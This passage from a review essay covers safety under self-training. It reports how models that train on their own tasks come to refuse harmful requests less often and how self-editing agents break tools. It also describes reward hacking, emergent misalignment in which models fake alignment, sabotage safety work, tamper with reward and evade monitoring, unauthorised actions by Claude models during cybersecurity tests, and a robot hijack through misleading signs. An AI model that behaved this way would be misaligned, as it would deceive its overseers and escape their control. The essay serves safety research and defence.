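The description may also leave out what makes the task dangerous. One of the examples that show AutoRT's filter how to respond is "Pour the kettle you are holding into the plant", which the sample answer accepts as watering the plants. Pouring the water is fine if it is cold, but a serious hazard if it has just boiled and someone is reaching across the table.

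Mistakes in the camera description have the same effect. Ahn and colleagues warn that the vision model can report objects that aren't there or misread a blurred image. If it misses a hand next to the cup, the rule about living things won't stop the task. People can also deceive a robot on purpose. Sermanet and colleagues give the example of a robot told to deliver a cake that is really a bomb. No constitution can catch this if the robot has only the text. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes an attack called CHAI, which hijacks robots by placing misleading written signs in front of their cameras.

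Recent tests of robots' movements confirm that a robot can complete a harmless task unsafely. The same review reports results from SafeVLA-Bench, which checks every moment of a simulated episode against safety rules. Robot policies that completed over 90 per cent of their tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18 to 28 per cent of episodes. In another set of simulated tasks, 38 to 56 per cent of successful attempts broke at least one safety rule. Another evaluation, in which a leading AI model directly controlled a real robot's hand, had to stop after unsafe actions damaged the hardware.

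*From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, similarly criticizes tests that score only a model's written answers, because they reveal little about physical consequences. It adds that resetting an episode after an accident doesn't show that a robot could recover from the same accident in the real world. Turchetta and colleagues' resets happen before an accident, so they protect the learner.

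Stopping the robot isn't always enough either. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) discusses IS-Bench, a test of household tasks in which the instruction is neutral and the danger develops during the task. Suppose a cloth slides towards the hob while a robot is cooking. The instruction gave no reason to reject the task, and stopping would leave the hob on, so the robot has to notice the change and deal with it.

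AutoRT relied on force limits and human supervisors to handle dangers that appeared during a task. Ahn and colleagues don't report how often these stopped a robot, or how many collisions and spills occurred, so we can't tell how much harm the written screening missed. They scored each recording for novelty but describe no score for harm. This could matter later because imitation learning copies the whole movement. If a robot brushes against someone's arm while picking up a cup, the recording still counts as a good example.

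## Self-training and safety: what self-generated tasks do to language models

A language model that trains on coding problems it generates itself may do no damage during training, but each update changes the same parameters that determine how it answers a request for help with fraud. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether systems that generate their own training tasks become less safe as they become more capable. They call this kind of change *misevolution*, and found it in every self-trained system they tested.

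### Harmful requests before and after self-training

Shao and colleagues studied two forms of self-training. With *self-generated data*, the system produces the problems or environments it trains on. Absolute Zero and AgentGen both do this. AgentGen generates simulated environments, writes planning tasks for them, and trains an agent on attempts at those tasks. With a *self-generated curriculum*, a program assesses what the agent can currently do and sets tasks of increasing difficulty. Their example is SEAgent, which operates ordinary desktop software. The categories overlap, since Absolute Zero also adjusts its problems to the solver.

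For Absolute Zero, the evaluation compared four trained models released by Zhao and colleagues, each with the model it started from. The models received harmful requests from HarmBench, HEx-PHI and SALAD-Bench directly, without any tricks to get round refusals. The table gives the percentage of safe responses on these three tests. For RedCode-Gen, which contains requests for malicious code, it gives the percentage of requests that the model refused.

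| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

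Every score fell, though some of the drops are small enough to be chance. The first model's drop on HarmBench, for example, comes from only 18 of the benchmark's 400 requests. But on SALAD-Bench, which has more than 21,000 requests, all four models lost between 5.7 and 9.4 points.

The largest change was in responses to requests for malicious code. The smaller Coder model refused 50 of the 160 requests before self-training and one afterwards. The drop may partly reflect a habit of answering every programming prompt with a program, which the training rewarded. Useless code also counts as a failure to refuse, so the figure doesn't measure how much working malware the model wrote.

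The starting models gave unsafe responses to about a third of the HarmBench requests even before self-training, and the two general ones were base versions, which developers normally train further before release. They are therefore a poor guide to how self-training would affect a finished product. AgentGen is a better guide in this respect because it started from a version of Llama 3.1 that had already had such further training. Its score on a 2,000-case test of agent safety also fell.

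To see when the change happens, Shao and colleagues repeated Absolute Zero's training on the two smaller models for 200 steps and ran HarmBench every ten steps. The safe rate fell gradually over the run, with no single point at which the models stopped refusing.

### An agent that operates a computer

SEAgent's curriculum had a similar effect. Shao and colleagues tested the agent on 140 cases from RiOSWorld, a benchmark of risky computer tasks. In some cases the user asks for something harmful, and in others the agent encounters a threat on the screen, such as a fake website that collects passwords. The agent completed the unsafe action in 39.5 per cent of cases before self-training and 55.3 per cent afterwards.

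On fake websites, the rate rose from 18.2 to 71.4 per cent. In another case, a user wanted to hide a horrific picture in an ordinary video to frighten viewers. The original agent refused harmful instructions like this one, while the self-trained agent opened an image editor and started work. Safety improved on tasks involving CAPTCHAs, where the rate fell from 44.4 to 12.5 per cent. With only 140 cases across ten categories, one or two cases can change a category's rate substantially.

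Part of the overall rise might be a side effect of greater competence. SEAgent's success rate on ordinary word-processing tasks rose from 4.4 to 31.8 per cent, and an agent that can complete more tasks can also complete more harmful ones. Shao and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4o judge whether the agent intended the unsafe action, even if it didn't complete it. That rate rose in most categories as well, so competence can't be the whole explanation.

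### Is self-generation the cause?

These results show that safety fell during self-training. They don't show that it fell because the models wrote their own tasks.

Shao and colleagues looked for harmful content in the problems and solutions that Absolute Zero had generated, and found only ordinary coding tasks. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the 7-billion-parameter Coder model on all the correctly solved problems from a run with that model, using imitation instead of reinforcement learning. The copy's safe rate on HarmBench was 52.25 per cent, compared with 63.5 per cent for the self-play version and 70.5 per cent for the original. Shao and colleagues suggest that the pressure to perform well may be a root cause of the decline. But both versions trained on self-generated problems, so the experiment compares training methods and does not test whether the origin of the tasks matters.

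Other tasks would probably have a similar effect. Qi, Zeng and colleagues, whom Shao and colleagues cite, found that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. The usual explanation is that safety training comes late and changes the model only slightly, so later training for another purpose can easily overwrite it. Absolute Zero may be especially vulnerable because it has no penalty for drifting away from the original model.

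Two more experiments in the misevolution study support the same conclusion, because their agents practised on existing benchmarks rather than on tasks they had invented. The first used a similarly named coding agent, SE-Agent, which records strategies from past attempts without changing the model's parameters. After three rounds on real software problems, Shao and colleagues put its notes in the prompt and ran RedCode-Gen. The refusal rate fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent.

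In the second, a program called AFlow searched for the best way to organise several calls to a model on a set of programming problems. The workflow it selected made three attempts and chose among them, and refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. If the model refuses 36.3 per cent of the time on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it refuses on all three only 4.8 per cent of the time (0.363³). A selection step that prefers any answer to a refusal would therefore produce nearly the whole drop, even though the model hasn't changed.

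A proper test of self-generation would train copies of one model with the same algorithm, for the same number of updates, on problems of similar difficulty. One copy would write its own problems, and another would train on problems written by people. A third could train on problems saved from the first copy's run, which would separate the effect of machine-written problems from the effect of learning to write them. Each version would need several runs. Researchers should also compare safety at equal levels of skill, in case one set of problems teaches more than another.

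Zhao and colleagues have already compared Absolute Zero with a model trained from the same starting point on 22,000 curated coding problems, so researchers could start by running the safety tests on both. If the two scored about the same, that would suggest that reinforcement learning on narrow tasks weakens refusals regardless of who writes the tasks. Self-generation would still matter in practice because it removes the limit on how long such training can continue.

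### Agents that rewrite their own instructions and tools

An agent can also change its later behaviour by editing the files it works from. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *SEABENCH*, using a simulated personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. The models' parameters stayed fixed, but depending on the experiment, the agent could edit its operating instructions, its procedures for storing and recalling information, or its reusable tools and skills.

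In the first part of each test sequence, the agent does a series of harmless tasks, gets feedback on whether it completed them but not on safety, and may update its files. Das and colleagues then freeze the files and give the agent new tasks in which the same habits might do harm. For example, an agent that learned to include every available detail in a summary for the user might send the same details to an employer. For comparison, a second agent with the same underlying model does the later tasks without having made any updates.

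The agents that had updated themselves failed on safety in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32 per cent), compared with 833 (24 per cent) for the agents that had not updated themselves. Both agents failed in 591 of those attempts, so more than half of the failures after self-updating also happened without it.

Task completion rose from 35.7 to 47.2 per cent. These rates cover only the 720 tests selected at the end, whereas the failure counts include every version of a task that the researchers tried. On the 720 selected tests, the self-updating agents failed on safety 316 times and the others had no safety failures.

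That zero follows from how Das and colleagues chose the tests. A program rewrote each task up to five times, looking for versions that the self-updating agent would fail and the other agent would pass. This is a reasonable way to find out what can go wrong, but it doesn't measure how often failures would happen in normal use. Das and colleagues acknowledge that the cases they found may not be representative. The search probably also widened the gap between 1,105 and 833, because the program was looking for tasks that produced that difference.

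A language model revised these tasks, so they were partly machine-generated, but the agents didn't set tasks for themselves. The benchmark therefore supports a narrower claim than the misevolution study does, namely that an update that helps with one task can make an agent less safe on a later one.

Editing tools and skills was the most dangerous, with failures in 55.8 per cent of the selected tests, compared with 38.8 per cent for instructions and 37.1 per cent for memory. One agent wrote a tool that removed private details only when the caller asked, instead of by default. The mistake carried over to every later task that used the tool.

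Errors inside tools are also hard to spot from the agent's reasoning. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads the reasoning before the agent responds. On held-out cases with one of the three models, it stopped 56 of 79 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about nine in ten of the failures that came from edited instructions or memory, but only 54.8 per cent of those from tools, because the reasoning can look fine even when a tool is causing harm.

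### When a task rewards cheating

Absolute Zero's coding problems are fairly hard to cheat on because Python computes the correct answer. Many other generators have a model write both the task and the test that scores it. If the test is flawed, the learner can pass without doing the task, which is called *reward hacking*, and reinforcement learning then makes that behavior more likely.

Choosing tasks by difficulty makes the problem worse. Suppose a generator writes a task that nobody can solve honestly, because its instructions contradict each other. The learner should fail all eight attempts, and any of the usual rules would discard the task. But if the learner fools the test in two of those attempts, Absolute Zero's formula would give the generator a reward of 0.75, and the task's learnability score would be 0.19, close to the maximum. Both measures would then favor a task that can only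 teach the learner to cheat.

As the learner gets better at this cheat, its success rate approaches 1 and the task drops out of training. By then the learner has learned the cheat, and a proposer trained on its own reward has learned to write tasks with that kind of flaw.

A model that learns to cheat on its training tasks may also start to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users, pretending to share its developer's aims and trying to sabotage safety work. Ordinary safety training with chat-style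 examples made it behave well in conversation, but some of the misconduct remained when it worked as an agent.

Three remedies helped: preventing the cheating, making safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that the cheat was acceptable. The third is easy to apply and useful where nobody can find every flaw that allows cheating. The model still cheated, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared, presumably because the model no longer learned to connect success with breaking the rules.

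Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a later experiment of the same kind. The company trained a large model on 80 real environments that it knew allowed cheating. In simulations, this model would take harmful actions to complete a task, tamper with its own reward and evade monitoring. The starting model and several of Anthropic's public models didn't behave as badly. Training another copy of the starting model on repaired versions of the same 80 environments would show how much of the change came from cheating and how much from extra training to raise a score.

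### What developers restricted in 2026

By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In February it had discarded three days of training on one model, which had started writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged over 10 per cent of them for problems that included cheating, broken tasks and wrong settings, and restored the flagged ones only after repairing them.

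The August post also announced a pause in training unreleased models in higher-risk reinforcement learning environments. The pause came after Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It lasted several weeks, while Anthropic built a monitor that can block dangerous actions as they happen. Most training then resumed, but some environments had to wait for human review. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI had paused some of its own training for two weeks in August.

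Anthropic's post doesn't say whether a person or a model wrote the tasks in these environments. It mentions that staff tested and fixed the environments they had built, but they could have written the tasks themselves or had a model write them. So the April figure isn't an error rate for machine-generated tasks. It is still relevant to them because the trouble came from how fast new environments arrived, and automatic generation makes them arrive faster.

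OpenAI's limits depended on the model and the kind of work, regardless of who wrote the tasks. In August 2026, OpenAI required its strictest security for all work on cybersecurity and on Astra, a model it thought might have critical cyber capabilities. A significant number of training and evaluation jobs stayed paused until they met the new standard, and safety research had priority in moving to it.

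In September, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases are hard to write even for a fixed set of tasks, and harder when a generator invents the tasks during the run, because the developer can't inspect them in advance. The developer then has to base the argument on the generator's limits, the checker's error rate and the conditions under which training stops.

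### Four ways to constrain self-training

Adding safety examples has the most direct supporting evidence. Absolute Zero's training lowered the 7-billion-parameter general model's safe rate from 64.0 to 59.5 per cent. Shao and colleagues then trained the model on 1,000 pairs of safer and less safe responses, which raised the rate to 62.75 per cent and recovered almost three quarters of the small loss. They didn't try mixing such examples in throughout the run. That seems better for a system that keeps training, because a repair at the end wears off once self-play starts again.

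Anthropic has some evidence that mixing helps. In a later assessment of its incidents, it examined biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is already doing. Anthropic found no single cause in its training, but adding more environments designed to teach good conduct reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. The examples probably have to resemble the situations that matter, since chat-style training in the 2025 study didn't fully carry over to agents. They also require human involvement, and avoiding that was the main attraction of self-training.

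Rejecting harmful tasks from the proposer, as AutoRT's filter does, would have done little here, because Absolute Zero's problems were already harmless. A filter that kept only solvable, well-specified tasks would be more useful, since it would remove many of the tasks that reward cheating. Training the model so that it doesn't stop refusing harmful requests would take something like CompassPlay's gradient comparison, which nobody has shown to work for safety.

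Checkers need a separate audit. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, tested nine models as judges on 150 pairs of answers in which length, formatting or a confident tone might disguise the worse answer. The models' average accuracy ranged from 36 to 54 per cent, so most did no better than guessing. When the judges were given a written list of criteria, the range rose to 64 to 84 per cent. Adding the list takes little work, but even the best judge rewarded the wrong answer about one time in six, and a learner that gets thousands of attempts will find those cases.

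Yu and colleagues also propose scoring random samples a second time and holding back the whole batch if the scores differ too much. They haven't tested this as a safeguard, but it should detect a judge that is erratic or has been tampered with. A judge with a consistent flaw would give the same wrong score twice, so the second score has to come from a different checker or a person. People also make mistakes, and Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false alarms.

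They also propose recording where each piece of training data came from and penalizing individual reasoning steps that look unsafe. The penalty would fill a gap in Absolute Zero's checks, but it could also teach the model to hide unsafe reasoning. For this reason, Anthropic tries not to train on its models' reasoning, and it treated a few cases where it did so by accident as a fault to fix.

Isolation is necessary whenever a learner runs model-written code, but it doesn't stop the learner from acquiring bad behaviors that persist after its release.

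Shao and colleagues therefore recommend keeping earlier versions and testing each update on a set of safety cases before accepting it. The decline they measured was gradual, so comparing each version only with the previous one could miss it. If the program checks the model every 10 steps and accepts any version that is at most 1 point less safe than the last, the model could lose 20 points over 200 steps without failing a check. Comparing each version with the original model avoids this. The test also has to be large enough to detect small drops. At a safe rate of about 60 per cent, the 400 requests in HarmBench give a standard error of roughly 2.4 points, too large to reliably detect a drop of 1 point. A test the size of SALAD-Bench could detect it.

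A check like this turns the safe rate into a constraint, like the cost limit in the maze. It would work whether or not self-generation causes the decline, and developers wouldn't need to know which problems are responsible. But it covers only the kinds of harm in the test set, and a developer who keeps restarting from the last version that passed will eventually select a model that does well on that particular test.
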